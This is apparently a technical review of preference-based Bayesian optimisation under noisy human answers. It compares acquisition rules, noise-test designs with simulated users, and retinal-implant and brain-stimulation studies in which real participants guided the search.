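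The second theorem covers answers from the logistic model with noise level λ. If the algorithm chooses the q options with the highest score, then

V with noise ≥ (highest V without noise) − λC

where C = W((q − 1)/e) and W is the Lambert function, the solution of W · exp(W) = z. C is about 0.28 for pairs, 0.60 for four options and 0.81 for six.

The constant comes from the average utility lost through wrong choices. If two options differ in utility by tλ, the person picks the worse one with probability 1/(1 + exp(t)) and loses tλ. The average loss is therefore tλ/(1 + exp(t)), which peaks at about 0.28λ when the difference is 1.28λ and the error rate is 22%. The average loss is lower for closer pairs because each error loses less utility, and for wider pairs because errors are rarer.

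The guarantee is strong only if λ is small compared with the gain a question could bring. A logistic curve as steep as the probit curve in the example has λ = 0.63, so λC is 0.17. If A against C were the best possible question, it would gain 0.20 without noise, and the theorem would guarantee a gain of only about 0.03 with noise. Both theorems also cover only the gain from the next duel. They don't show that the rule is best over a whole budget of 24 duels, where an early question may be worth asking because of what it makes possible later.

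### When expected improvement never converges

Astudillo and colleagues also prove that simple regret under their rule, averaged over the prior, approaches zero faster than 1/n as the number of duels n grows. Their proof uses the learner's uncertainty about the correct ranking of the options. On average, each duel reduces this uncertainty by an amount at least proportional to the chance that the current recommendation is wrong. Since the uncertainty is finite at the start, that chance must fall towards zero.

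The result requires a finite list of options, two options per question and three further conditions:

- No two options have exactly the same utility.
- The person chooses the better option in every pair with at least some fixed probability above one half.
- For any two options, the expected gain from switching to the other stays within fixed multiples of the probability that the other is better.

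The conditions hold if all differences in utility lie between two positive limits and the person follows a logistic or probit model. They also hold for a Gaussian-process prior if the person's error rate is constant. They don't hold for the usual combination in this field, a Gaussian process with a logistic or probit link, because a Gaussian process allows differences arbitrarily close to zero, where the person's accuracy falls to one half.

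Expected improvement can fail to converge even when all these conditions hold. The version in this proof, qEI, comes from Siivola and colleagues. It scores a pair by the expected amount by which the better option exceeds the incumbent's expected utility, and counts any shortfall as zero. Astudillo and colleagues' counterexample has four options and four possible utility functions. The probabilities below are one choice that satisfies their conditions:

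| Option | Case 1 (15%) | Case 2 (15%) | Case 3 (35%) | Case 4 (35%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |

Option 2 is the incumbent, with a known utility of 0. Options 3 and 4 are either both better (30% chance) or both worse (70%). Comparing 3 with 4 has a qEI of 0.3, because the better of the two is worth 1 if both beat option 2. Comparing 2 with 3 scores only 0.225. The algorithm therefore compares 3 with 4, and the answer shows which of them is better but not whether either beats option 2. The scores keep the same order after every answer, so the algorithm repeats this comparison forever and always recommends option 2, with an expected regret of 0.3.

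EUBO scores the pair of options 3 and 4 at −0.05, because it also counts the cases where both are bad. It scores option 2 paired with either of them at 0.225. If the person errs in 10% of duels, one vote for option 3 over option 2 raises the probability that option 3 is better from 30% to 79%.

This failure matters most when the person already has a good, familiar option, such as a hearing-aid wearer's usual setting. Astudillo and colleagues simulated a similar situation by starting the search with many comparisons between one good option and random alternatives. Expected improvement soon stopped making progress because it avoided the good option, while qEUBO kept improving. The two rules behave alike early in an ordinary search because the incumbent's expected utility is still low. The better option in a pair usually exceeds it, so counting shortfalls as zero makes little difference.

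In Astudillo and colleagues' main tests, qEUBO gave the best results on five of six problems with moderate noise and took 7 to 12 seconds to choose each pair. Other comparisons show smaller differences. *LILO* (2025), which studies optimisation with feedback in ordinary language, compared several rules for choosing comparisons and found qEUBO only slightly better. Wu and Gardner found a newer form of expected improvement competitive with qEUBO. The counterexample is a good reason to prefer qEUBO, but a user may not notice the difference in a short search.

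### The exact knowledge gradient

The knowledge gradient is the expected improvement in the learner's recommendation after one more answer, which equals V minus the expected utility of the current recommendation. Wu and Gardner calculate it exactly for noisy duels under the probit model, using the closed-form update of the posterior mean. For each pair, the algorithm finds the option it would recommend after each possible answer and averages the two options' expected utilities, weighted by the probability of each answer. It searches for the pair and the two future recommendations together, which avoids a separate search for every possible pair. The calculation is exact only for the next answer, because the posterior from earlier answers is approximate.

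The table compares the two scores for A's three opponents. It assumes that the learner will recommend one of the two options in the duel:

| Opponent | Gain under EUBO | Knowledge gradient, v = 1 | Knowledge gradient, v = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.080 | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| C | 0.200 | 0.108 | 0 |
| D | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |

With v = 1, both rules choose C, but the knowledge gradient gives the near-tie with B a much lower score because the answer would be unreliable. Wu and Gardner describe EUBO as a lower bound on the knowledge gradient, which is true without noise, but the example shows that EUBO can be higher when answers are noisy.

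With v = 9, the knowledge gradient scores B above C. A single vote for C would leave A ahead by 0.40, so it wouldn't change the recommendation and adds nothing to C's score. Several votes for C could change it, but the rule looks only one answer ahead. EUBO still chooses C because it ignores the noise. High noise can therefore push the exact rule towards near-ties, which is the same mistake that a rule based on total uncertainty makes.

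The knowledge gradient had a different problem in Wu and Gardner's error-free simulation, where assuming v = 1 left it slightly behind EUBO. The test problem was the two-dimensional Levy function, which has many local peaks, and both rules found the right region. EUBO then compared pairs of options very close to the estimated peak, which was useful because the answers were reliable. The knowledge gradient's choices were more cautious than they needed to be. It compared options on either side of the peak to infer the peak's position from the slope.

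The exact rule still did better than nearly all the other methods on their six test functions. It should be most useful when the learner has a good estimate of the noise, which a short session rarely provides. Wang and colleagues instead adjust EUBO to make it more robust to noise, and model the utility function with a group of neural networks.

### Questions with more than two options

An algorithm can show the user four options instead of two and ask for the best. The choice then gives at most two bits of information instead of one, and it shows that the user preferred the winner to each of the other three. Siivola and colleagues give the example of food development, where this is practical because a manufacturer produces several samples at once and people have to taste them while they are fresh.

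How much it helps to put more options in each question depends on whether progress is measured per option tried or per question answered. Siivola and colleagues plotted performance against the number of options tried and found no clear difference between questions with two to six options. Astudillo and colleagues plotted it against the number of questions and found that four options reduced regret considerably faster than two, with a smaller and less consistent gain from six. They presented this as a contrast with the earlier result, but the two studies may not disagree. Someone who has tried 48 options has answered 24 questions with two options each but only 12 with four, so if performance is equal for the same number of options, the larger questions give faster progress per question.

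*Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* supports this explanation. It tested qEUBO with one, two or four new options per question and found about the same performance for a given number of options tried. Searches with two new options per question needed half as many decisions as those with one, and searches with four needed a quarter. The number of options to try stays the same, so larger questions are more helpful when an option takes a second to look at, as with pictures, than when each one requires another walk in an exoskeleton.

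Asking for a full ranking instead of the best option seems to add little. In Siivola and colleagues' tests with four options, the acquisition function mattered more than the type of answer. Fauvel and Chalk extended their rule to three options by choosing both challengers together, so that all the comparisons had high reducible uncertainty. This worked better than drawing each challenger separately by Thompson sampling, which can produce two nearly identical challengers.

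These simulations assume that people judge each option as accurately in a group of four as in a pair. A listener who has to remember four sounds may well make more mistakes. Even if accuracy stayed the same, the constant in Astudillo and colleagues' guarantee more than doubles when the number of options goes from two to four, so noise weakens the guarantee more quickly.

### Local search in many dimensions

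All the rules above search the whole set of options. This becomes inefficient with dozens of parameters, because almost every region remains unfamiliar and the algorithm keeps finding new places to explore. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* tests three methods that stay near a promising option instead:

- TuRPBO uses Thompson sampling or qEUBO inside a box around the current best option, called a trust region. The box doubles in width after a run of wins by new options and halves after a run of losses.
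- GIPBO uses duels near the current point to estimate the direction in which utility rises fastest, then takes a step that way.
- PrefSQP also estimates how the utility function curves, which helps it choose the direction and length of the step.

GIPBO and PrefSQP run d local duels before each step, where d is the number of parameters. GIPBO also keeps a minimum distance between the current point and each new option, since people may not be able to tell very similar options apart.

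The largest test involved a simulated walking robot with 102 parameters. Each search started from the best of 510 random settings and then tried 1,020 more. TuRPBO's best setting scored 275 on average, compared with 122 for qEUBO's. The difference was even larger when scores were summed over all trials, with totals of about 37,500 for TuRPBO and −7,000 for qEUBO. qEUBO searches globally and kept trying settings that performed badly, while TuRPBO's local search stayed near one that already worked.

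Local search helps less when the function is smooth or has few parameters, and it depends on a good starting point. When the robot searches began from two random settings, GIPBO and PrefSQP found worse settings than random search. TuRPBO was more reliable because its box initially covers most of each parameter's range, but on a robot with 33 parameters it did no better than random search.

Noise also causes problems for trust regions. With 30 parameters, TuRPBO enlarges the box only after 30 wins in a row and shrinks it only after 30 losses in a row. If every new option were better and the person chose correctly 90% of the time, any given 30 duels would all be wins only 4% of the time. A wrong answer can also replace the current best option with a worse one and move the box in the wrong direction.

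These methods currently suit simulations and automated comparisons better than individual users, because a person will not answer a thousand questions. A hearing aid with three adjustable frequency bands doesn't need these methods. For a device with many more settings, a designer could start from the manufacturer's default and search nearby, though *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* leaves tests with real people to future work.

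## Noise tests with simulated users and what they find

An experimenter can't measure how far a real person ends up from their best option, because nobody knows that person's utilities. With a simulated user, the experimenter chooses the utility function, so they can calculate the regret exactly. They can also raise the noise level while keeping everything else the same. In these tests, searches get worse as noise rises, and the best method usually stays ahead, but by a smaller margin. It is harder to tell how much noise is too much, because studies set their noise levels in different ways and most test only two or three.

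### How a test works

A test starts with a function whose maximum is known. The Ackley function, which has one highest peak surrounded by many small bumps, is often used. In each duel, the simulated user calculates the utilities of the two options, adds random errors, and picks the option with the higher total. The optimiser receives only this choice. After each duel, the experimenter records the option the optimiser would recommend and calculates its simple regret. The experimenter repeats the search with new random seeds, which change the starting pairs and the errors, and plots the average regret against the number of duels. Repeating the test at other noise levels gives one curve per level for each method.

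Some simulated users have utility functions based on real people's choices. Astudillo and colleagues collected 100 answers from people who compared computer-animated particle effects and chose the one that looked more like fire. They fitted a model to the answers and used it as a simulated user's utility function. This gives the function a realistic shape, but the simulated user's errors still follow the logistic model, however noisy the original answers were.

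| Study | Utility functions in the noise test | Duels per search | Runs | Noise levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astudillo and colleagues | Ackley (6 dimensions), fire animation (5), sushi (4) | 166–174 | 50 or 100 | 10%, 20% and 30% errors among the top 1% of options |
| Wu and Gardner | 6 functions, 2–7 dimensions | 108–128 | 20 | 10% and 30% errors among the top 1% |
| *DT-PBO* | 8 functions, 2–6 dimensions | 220 | 20 | Multiples of the median utility difference |
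| Wang and colleagues | 6 design problems, 2–10 dimensions | 10 or 20, then one per design tried | 20 | Standard deviation of 0, 0.1 and 0.5 |
| Keswani and colleagues | Linear functions of 3–15 features | 5–50 | 50 | A range of standard deviations, in the answers or in the weights |

Many of these searches are far longer than a real tuning session. Wu and Gardner's shortest search used 108 duels, more than four times the Widex cap of 24. Wu and Gardner, like Astudillo and colleagues, also start with four randomly chosen duels per dimension. For a hearing aid with three frequency bands, that would take 12 of the 24 duels.

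Studies also differ in which option they score, which matters a great deal when answers are noisy. Wang and colleagues calculate regret from the best design tried so far, whether or not the algorithm has identified it as the best. This regret can fall even if every answer is random, because trying more designs will turn up better ones by chance. The other optimisation studies score the option with the highest estimated utility. This is closer to what a user experiences, since a hearing-aid wearer doesn't benefit from a good setting that the algorithm tried but didn't recommend.

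Averaging can hide failures too. Astudillo and colleagues average the logarithm of the regret. Suppose nine searches end with a regret of 0.01 and one ends with a regret of 1. The ordinary average is 0.11, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.016, which is close to the regret of a typical search and barely reflects the failed one. Noise can cause occasional failures like this when several early answers happen to be mistakes.

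Error bars also differ between papers. *DT-PBO* shows one standard deviation across 20 runs, which measures how much individual runs vary. Wang and colleagues show one standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the average and, for 20 runs, would be less than a quarter as long. Two methods in *DT-PBO* may therefore have clearly different averages even if their error bars overlap.

### Making noise levels comparable

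How often a noise level of 0.5 reverses a simulated user's preferences depends on how much the utilities vary. Wang and colleagues used the same three noise standard deviations on all six problems. In their vehicle-safety problem, the utilities span only about 0.6. At a noise level of 0.5, the simulated user prefers the worst design to the best one 12% of the time, and is wrong 42% of the time when two utilities differ by 0.1. In their car-cab problem, the utility is 50 times a product of nine terms, one per design outcome. Raising all nine outcomes from 0.5 to 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, increases the utility from about 94 to about 212, so noise of 0.5 would almost never reverse that preference.

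Astudillo and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the noise separately for each function. They sampled many random options, kept the top 1%, and set the noise so that the simulated user would make a mistake in 10%, 20% or 30% of random pairs from this group. Wu and Gardner reused the 10% and 30% error rates with the probit model.

The steps between these levels are larger than they look. In this example, the options form a two-dimensional disc, and utility falls with the square of the distance from a peak at its centre. The table shows the noise level λ that produces each error rate in the logistic model, as a share of the drop in utility from the peak to the edge of the top 1% of options.

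| Errors among the top 1% | Noise level λ | Duels needed to settle a very close pair, relative to the 10% level |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.08 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.18 | 5 |
| 30% | 0.36 | 20 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 100 |

Raising the error rate from 10% to 30% multiplies the noise level by about 4.5. Telling a close pair apart then takes about 20 times as many duels, because the number needed grows with the square of the noise level.

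*DT-PBO* scales the noise to the whole set of options instead. For each function, it takes the median difference in utility across 10,000 random pairs and multiplies it by a number r to get the standard deviation of the noise in the difference. When a pair has the median difference, the simulated user gets it wrong 16% of the time at r = 1 and 2% of the time at r = 0.5.

These two schemes control errors at different stages of a search. Early duels often compare options from all over the set, while late duels compare good options with one another. The next table shows both schemes applied to the same kind of round peak in two and six dimensions, using the logistic model for the top-1% levels and the probit model for r.

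| Noise setting | Errors among the top 1%, 2 dimensions | Errors among all pairs, 2 dimensions | Errors among the top 1%, 6 dimensions | Errors among all pairs, 6 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% among the top 1% | 10% | 0.1% | 10% | 2.4% |
| 30% among the top 1% | 30% | 0.5% | 30% | 10% |
| r = 0.1 | 45% | 2.3% | 10% | 2.4% |

In two dimensions, the top 1% of options lie within a tenth of the distance from the peak to the edge. In six dimensions, they extend 46% of the way, so they include options much worse than the best. A simulated user in two dimensions who makes 30% errors when comparing options in the top 1% gets only one random pair in 200 wrong, and so can guide the early search almost perfectly. Setting r to 0.1 makes early errors about equally common in two and six dimensions, but near the peak the user in two dimensions then chooses almost at random.

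Neither scheme therefore keeps a noise level comparable across functions and throughout a search. Results would be much easier to compare if experimenters reported the error rate both among good options and among random ones. They would also need to state the range of options. Wu and Gardner let each coordinate of the Ackley function run from −32.768 to 32.768, while Astudillo and colleagues used −2 to 2. The top 1% of options in the wider range covers a much larger region around the peak, so a 10% error rate among them corresponds to a different amount of noise.

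A constant error rate is easier to compare, because a rate of 20% applies to every pair on every function. It is unrealistic but could still be useful as an additional test, because it makes early mistakes much more common than the other two schemes do.

### Results as the noise rises

In Astudillo and colleagues' tests, every method did worse as the noise increased. Their own rule, qEUBO, picks the pair with the highest expected utility of the better option. It did best at all three noise levels on all three functions, and its lead was largest when the simulated user made the fewest mistakes.

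They point out that this agrees with their guarantee, in which the possible loss from ignoring errors grows in proportion to the noise level. In the two-dimensional example, the guarantee allows a loss of 2% of the drop from the peak to the edge of the top 1% at a 10% error rate, and 10% of that drop at a 30% error rate. A simpler effect is probably also involved, since unreliable answers leave every method short of information and choosing better questions can make up only part of the shortage.

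Astudillo and colleagues plot the regret at each noise level but do not state by what factor it grows. We can estimate the factor roughly for the last stage of a search. With a fixed number of duels, the smallest difference in utility that can be detected from a person's answers is proportional to the noise level. Going from 10% to 30% errors would therefore make that difference, and roughly the regret, about 4.5 times as large in the two-dimensional example. Regret would grow less in a search that has not yet found the right region, because most comparisons are still easy at that stage.

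Wu and Gardner found that their exact knowledge gradient, which accounts for errors in the next answer, beat the other methods on five of six functions at the 10% noise level. At both noise levels, it did better than nearly all the other methods. The newer form of expected improvement also performed comparably, although they had not adapted it to duels. Their searches used 100 chosen duels, compared with 150 in the searches where Astudillo and colleagues saw an older form of expected improvement stall, so Wu and Gardner's searches may have ended before a similar stall became obvious.

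In *DT-PBO*, the order of the methods changed when noise was added. The decision tree then did at least as well as both Gaussian-process methods on every function except the six-dimensional Hartmann. Without noise, it had been behind on both Hartmann and Rosenbrock, which are smooth functions. The tree gives all the settings in a region the same utility, which may help mistaken answers average out. Noise may also have stopped the Gaussian processes from locating the peak precisely, which is their main advantage on a smooth function.

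Wang and colleagues compared a group of eight neural networks with a Gaussian process, and the networks did better at all three noise levels. The gap was especially clear on the vehicle-safety problem at a noise level of 0.5, where answers were close to random. The Gaussian process became much worse there, while the networks remained reasonably effective.

In that test, the networks had help beyond the user's answers, which were almost pure noise. Wang and colleagues built the networks so that a better outcome can never lower the estimated utility. This is true of the simulated user in the vehicle-safety problem, so the networks start with a correct assumption about the user's preferences. The best design also lies at a corner of the allowed range, and Wang and colleagues note that Bayesian optimisers tend to explore the boundary anyway. Finally, their measure of regret counts good designs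 that the algorithm has tried, even if it has not identified them. The test therefore shows that a correct assumption about the utility function is valuable when answers are poor, but not that the networks can learn much from such answers.

Wang and colleagues also counted the simulated user's mistakes. The user generally made more mistakes with the networks than with the Gaussian process, even though the networks achieved lower regret. This is probably because the networks reached the good designs sooner, and those designs are close in value, so the user is more likely to choose the wrong one.

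Noise can also change which rule for choosing pairs works best. Wang and colleagues compared the original version of EUBO with one that treats the two options' utilities as independent. The independent version did better in most problems at a noise level of 0.1, but the original was as good or occasionally better without noise. They suggest that wrong answers can lead the networks to learn false correlations between options, which the independent version ignores.

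### When choosing questions stops helping

In Keswani and colleagues' simulations, choosing questions by the Bayesian method kept its advantage over asking random questions when the noise was in the answers, but lost it when the person's weights varied from question to question. This was the clearest such loss in these tests. The simulated people judged options with 3 to 15 features, each scored from 1 to 10, using feature weights drawn at random between −1 and 1. A linear classifier trained on the answers to up to 50 questions then predicted 1,000 new choices. All the methods used the same kind of classifier, so any difference in accuracy came from the questions.

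With noise of standard deviation σ = 2 in the answers, the Bayesian method overtook random questioning after only 20 questions. Keswani and colleagues also tested a method that fits a boundary between the two possible answers and asks about the pair closest to it. This method beat random questioning when answer noise was low but was no better when it was high. With noise in the weights, the method did about as well as random questioning at almost every noise level above zero.

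However, the two kinds of noise differ in strength at the same σ. Noise in the answer is added once, while noise in each weight is multiplied by the difference between the options on that feature. The table shows approximate error rates on random pairs, assuming the features are independent and evenly spread over their range.

| Features | Errors with σ = 2 in the answer | Errors with σ = 2 in the weights |
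|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% | 32% |
| 10 | 8% | 26% |

Noise with a σ of 0.5 in the weights causes about as many errors as noise with a σ of 2 in the answers. Some of the difference between the two experiments may therefore come from the amount of noise rather than its source. Setting both kinds of noise to produce the same error rate on random pairs would have separated the two effects.

There is also a reason to expect the source of the noise to matter. If the noise is in the answer, the algorithm can get a more reliable answer by choosing options that differ more, provided the difference in utility also grows. Noise in the weights grows in proportion to the differences between the options, so making them more different in the same direction doesn't help. The Bayesian method selects pairs with very different features and an uncertain winner. With noisy weights, the answers to many of those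 questions are close to coin flips, which the method's model doesn't account for because it places the noise in the answer.

The later optimisation tests don't show whether an optimiser beats random questioning when the user's weights vary, because Wu and Gardner, Wang and colleagues, and *DT-PBO* all put the noise in the answers. Wu and Gardner included random pairs among the methods they compared, and the knowledge gradient still beat nearly every other method at the 30% noise level. An optimiser may still do better than random questioning when the weights vary, since it only needs to find a good option, not predict every choice.

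### Learners that don't know the noise level

Noise harms a search by making the user's answers less informative, and it does further harm if the learner assumes the wrong error rate and so gives those answers the wrong weight. An experimenter can measure the first effect alone by giving the learner the true noise level and the correct link function. Repeating the test without this information shows how much its absence harms the search.

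The error rate a learner assumes affects how large a lead one option needs before the learner stops. Suppose it starts by treating two options as equally likely to be better, then repeats the same duel until the probability for one of them exceeds 98%. With an assumed error rate of 10%, it stops when one option is two votes ahead, but with 30% it needs a lead of five.

| True error rate | Assumed error rate | Average number of duels | Learner's confidence | Chance that it is right |
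|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.4 | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| 10% | 30% | 6.2 | 98.6% | 99.998% |
| 30% | 30% | 12.1 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 30% | 10% | 3.4 | 98.8% | 84.5% |

A learner that assumes too much noise asks more questions than it needs to, but its result is very reliable. If it assumes too little, it asks fewer questions but is wrong about one time in six, even when it assigns a probability close to 1 to being right. A noise test that changes only the true error rate can't separate the effect of this overconfidence from the unavoidable effect of poor answers.

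None of the five studies gives the learner the true noise level in its noise tests. Astudillo and colleagues come closest to matching the learner to the simulated user. Both use the logistic model, and the learner estimates the noise level from the answers.

Wu and Gardner fix the learner's noise at 1 whatever the true level. The learner can still fit a less noisy user by spreading out its estimated utilities until noise of 1 is small in comparison. But fitting a user who never makes mistakes would require an unlimited spread, which the prior on the kernel settings discourages. This may explain why the knowledge gradient was too cautious in their error-free test.

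*DT-PBO* sets the tree's noise variance to a quarter of the prior variance of each region's utility. This assumes that a person chooses wrongly in about 15% of duels between two typical regions. If the utilities of random options follow a bell curve, this corresponds to an r of about 0.74. The tree would give too little weight to the choices of a less noisy user and too much to those of a noisier one. A separate test varied the variance ratio and found little effect on the final regret except at the extremes. Because that test varied the assumed noise and the noise test varied the user's actual errors, the two together don't show what happens when the assumed noise is far too low for a noisy user.

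Wang and colleagues' networks have no noise parameter. Training penalises a network when it ranks a pair against the user's answer, or agrees with the answer by too small a margin. Training stops early only if the network satisfies every answer, including the wrong ones. The networks' protection against errors comes from the rule about better outcomes and from averaging over eight networks that started from different random weights.

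### Noise levels and errors the tests leave out

None of the optimisation studies reports a breakdown point, the noise level at which a method becomes no better than a simple alternative, such as asking random questions or recommending a setting without asking anything. Keswani and colleagues come closest to finding one, because they compare chosen and random questions over a range of noise levels. An experimenter could look for an optimiser's breakdown point by raising the error rate towards 50% and finding where its regret curve meets that of the alternative.

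Astudillo and colleagues, and Wu and Gardner, test error rates only up to 30% among the top 1% of options. In the two-dimensional example, raising the error rate to 40% would more than double the noise level again. Their results can't show whether a method would get worse gradually beyond 30% or suddenly fail to find the right region. How much noise a method can handle also depends on the number of duels. A method that copes with 30% errors after 150 chosen duels might, after only 24, be no better than a good default.

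The simulated users' errors are also unrealistically easy for a learner to handle. In the optimisation tests, the errors are independent and follow a probit or logistic model, and a learner with a link function usually assumes the right one. Under these models, mistakes on easy pairs are extremely rare. At the 10% level in two dimensions, the simulated user gets about one random pair in 1,000 wrong. A real person who taps the wrong side of the screen 2% of the time would make about 20 times as many mistakes on such pairs. Mistakes on easy pairs are also the most likely to steer a search away from the best region.

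None of these optimisation tests includes a user who consistently makes the same error, such as always favouring the second sound they hear or misjudging one setting in the same way. Asking such a user again may only increase the learner's confidence in a wrong estimate.

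## Noise tests carried over to real people

The best way to find out whether a noise test predicts results in practice is to run the same search with a simulated user and then with real people. Research on retinal implants comes closest to this. In simulation, the search worked well until about two-thirds of the duels were decided almost at random. Real people agreed with the simulated user in only about half of the duels, as they would by guessing, but nearly all of them preferred the tuned result.

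### A retinal implant with 13 unknown settings

A retinal implant restores some vision to blind people by stimulating surviving cells in the retina with electrodes. Each electrode produces a spot of light called a phosphene. Phosphenes vary between patients in size, shape and brightness, and many look like streaks because the current also activates nearby nerve fibres. The same stimulation might look like an 8 to one patient and a smear to another.

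In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Deep Stimulus Encoding in Visual Prostheses*, Granley, Chalk and colleagues (2023) simulated an implant with 225 electrodes, each with its own amplitude, frequency and pulse duration. That makes 675 numbers per image, far too many to tune with duels. They therefore trained an encoder, a neural network that calculates the stimulation from the image and 13 numbers describing the patient, such as typical phosphene size and the implant's position. The duels only have to find these 13 numbers, which the encoder can then use for any image.

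In each duel, the patient sees a handwritten digit encoded with two sets of numbers and picks the better version. The learner fits a Gaussian process with a probit link and chooses pairs by the Maximally Uncertain Challenge rule, which compares the current favourite with the challenger whose duel has the most reducible uncertainty. Granley and colleagues chose the kernel in advance, using 600 random duels with each of ten other simulated patients.

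The simulated patient follows a logistic rule. If d(A) is the error between image A and the target digit, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp( −(d(B) − d(A)) / σ ))

The utility of an image is therefore −d, and σ is the noise level. The error d combines pixel differences with differences in the features that an image-recognition network extracts. Granley and colleagues normally set σ to 0.01, because human observers found the better image obvious when the errors differed by more than that. When the errors differ by exactly 0.01, the simulated patient picks the better image only 73% of the time, so this setting is fairly cautious.

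The table shows the results. The guessed settings have a range of scores because Granley and colleagues used either the middle of each number's range or random values.

| Encoder | Error d | Digits that a classifier recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional encoder | 5.68 | 51% |
| Neural network with guessed patient numbers | 0.25–1.1 | 59–78% |
| Neural network tuned by duels | 0.07 | 92% |
| Neural network with the true patient numbers | 0.05 | 96% |

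Tuning improved on the guessed settings for 99 of 100 simulated patients. The search came close to the result obtained with the true numbers after about 75 duels, but the images were already good after 20.

### Where tuning stopped helping

Granley and colleagues then ran the search with 25 simulated patients at five noise levels. They reported noise as the share of duels in which the better image had a 50–65% chance of winning. This share differs from the error rate because the patient still picks the better image at least half the time in these duels. The third column shows the range of overall error rates possible for each share.

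| σ | Duels close to a coin flip | Possible overall error rate | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 26% | 9–39% | Similar to the noise-free search |
| 0.01 | 38% | 13–41% | Similar to the noise-free search |
| 0.02 | 48% | 17–42% | Similar to the noise-free search |
| 0.05 | About 67% | 23–45% | Similar to guessed settings, or slightly better |

The duels stopped being worth the patient's time somewhere between the last two noise levels. Most noise tests never reach this kind of breakdown point. The percentages apply only to this search, because they depend on which pairs the algorithm showed.

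Schoinas, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Deep Human-in-the-Loop Optimization for Retinal Implants Using Sighted Participants*, describe the search as effective even when simulated users chose at random in two out of three trials. This overstates the original result, in which the search did little or no better than an unpersonalised encoder at that noise level. The highest tested level at which it clearly worked was 48% random choices.

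Granley and colleagues also tested patients whose vision didn't match the encoder's assumptions. In one test, the current needed to produce a phosphene differed from the assumed value by up to 300%. In another, the patient's parameters lay outside the range used in training. In both tests, the tuned encoder beat the guessed settings. It even beat an encoder that had the patient's true parameters, because tuning through duels could find other values that partly compensated for the mismatch.

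### Seventeen people in place of the simulated patient

Schoinas and colleagues repeated these two tests and the standard one with 17 sighted students, who viewed simulated prosthetic vision on a monitor. Each student received a random set of the 13 numbers that determined how the phosphenes looked. Participants answered 60 duels in each condition and then 39 more to evaluate the result. The screen described the target in words, such as "number eight", and showed a brightness value beside each image because a monitor can't reproduce painfully bright phosphenes. Participants learned beforehand that a brightness of 2 was ideal.

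Schoinas and colleagues say that earlier tests used only simulated users. But according to Granley and colleagues, sighted people guided the search in a 2022 study by Fauvel and Chalk, which used a simpler model of vision.

The new participants clearly liked the tuned encoder. The odds in the table come from a statistical model of their choices.

| Condition | Participants who favoured the tuned encoder | Average odds of choosing it over the conventional encoder |
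|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16 of 17 | About 800 to 1 |
| Wrong assumptions about the current needed | 17 of 17 | About 97 to 1 |
| Patient numbers outside the training range | 14 of 17 | About 7 to 1 |

However, participants made the same choice as the simulated patient in only about 50% of duels. In the standard condition, the search ended with an error of 0.27, compared with 0.07 in simulation. By this measure, the tuned encoder was no better than the best guessed setting in the 2023 study, which had an error of 0.25.

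Some of the gap may exist because the search ran for only 60 duels, while the simulated search needed about 75. The two figures may also measure slightly different things. Schoinas and colleagues call both mean squared errors, but the 2023 figure also includes differences in image features. Neither point explains why people agreed with the simulated patient no more often than chance.

### Why people and the simulated patient disagreed

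One possible explanation is that the participants were guessing, since random answers would agree with any simulated user half the time. Even the noisiest simulated patient in the 2023 test must have picked the image with the lower error in at least 55% of duels, so the participants were noisier by this standard. With 1,020 duels per condition, the sampling error is only about three percentage points if the answers are independent.

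Participants are very unlikely to have been guessing in the evaluation duels, though. If each of the 17 had been equally likely to favour either encoder, the chance of at least 16 favouring the tuned one would be about 1 in 7,300. But these duels were easier than those in the search, where both images came from the neural network and could look very similar. A person could have guessed through most of the search and still answered the evaluation duels perfectly.

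Schoinas and colleagues also take the fall in error during the search as evidence that the participants' choices improved the encoder. This is suggestive, but the search started from random settings, so the error might have fallen just because the search moved away from extreme ones. Running the same search with coin flips in place of the participants' answers would show how much of the improvement came from their choices.

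Schoinas and colleagues favour another possible explanation, that participants had consistent preferences but a different utility function. This seems plausible because a participant asked to aim for a "number eight" may be happy with an eight that is slightly too large or in the wrong place, while a pixel-based measure penalises it heavily. Participants could also judge the brightness from the displayed value. If their utility function was different, the error of 0.27 measures the distance from a goal they weren't pursuing.

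Two reasonable measures of image quality should still agree more often than chance, since both should score a recognisable digit above a shapeless glare. The average could hide agreement on such easy comparisons. If a participant agreed with the simulated patient in 8 of the 10 easiest duels and in half of the other 50, overall agreement would be only 55%.

The third explanation is that the baseline was weak. The conventional encoder had an error of 5.68 in simulation, so almost any setting of the neural network should beat it, even one that wasn't tuned using a person's answers. The odds of 800 to 1 are therefore better evidence for the neural network than for tuning it with duels.

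Schoinas and colleagues report that participants significantly preferred the tuned neural network to the untuned one in all three conditions, which is the best evidence that the duels helped. They report average odds only for the comparison with the conventional encoder, so it is hard to tell how much tuning helped. When the encoder's assumptions about current were wrong, the untuned network sometimes produced overexposed images. A few correct answers to easy duels would be enough to avoid those.

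People probably rejected the worst images reliably, which was enough to improve on the untuned encoder, and guessed or used their own criteria when the images were similar. The study supports using duels to tune the implant, but gives little reason to think the 48% level from the simulation applies to people. Blind people with real implants may also answer differently, since their phosphenes fade over time and the simulated ones did not.

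### Stimulating the brain and spinal cord

In some experiments, researchers can check people's answers against what they know about the body. *Efficiently searching through large tACS parameter spaces using closed-loop Bayesian optimization* (Lorenz, Simmons and colleagues, 2019) reports two studies of the flashes people see when weak alternating currents pass between electrodes on their scalp. The researchers searched for the frequency and phase (how far out of step two currents are) that produced the strongest flashes. Each study had ten participants, who answered 20 duels per search. A search took about five minutes and covered up to 312 combinations.

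Participants who noticed no difference or saw no flashes had to pick at random. To see how much this might matter, Lorenz and colleagues simulated raters with 100%, 90% and 80% sensitivity on three test functions. The search still worked at low sensitivity on two of them, but on the third it tended to settle on a lower peak. Expected improvement, the acquisition function used with real participants, did worse at low sensitivity than one that explored more. The simulations used 39 duels, nearly twice as many as the real searches.

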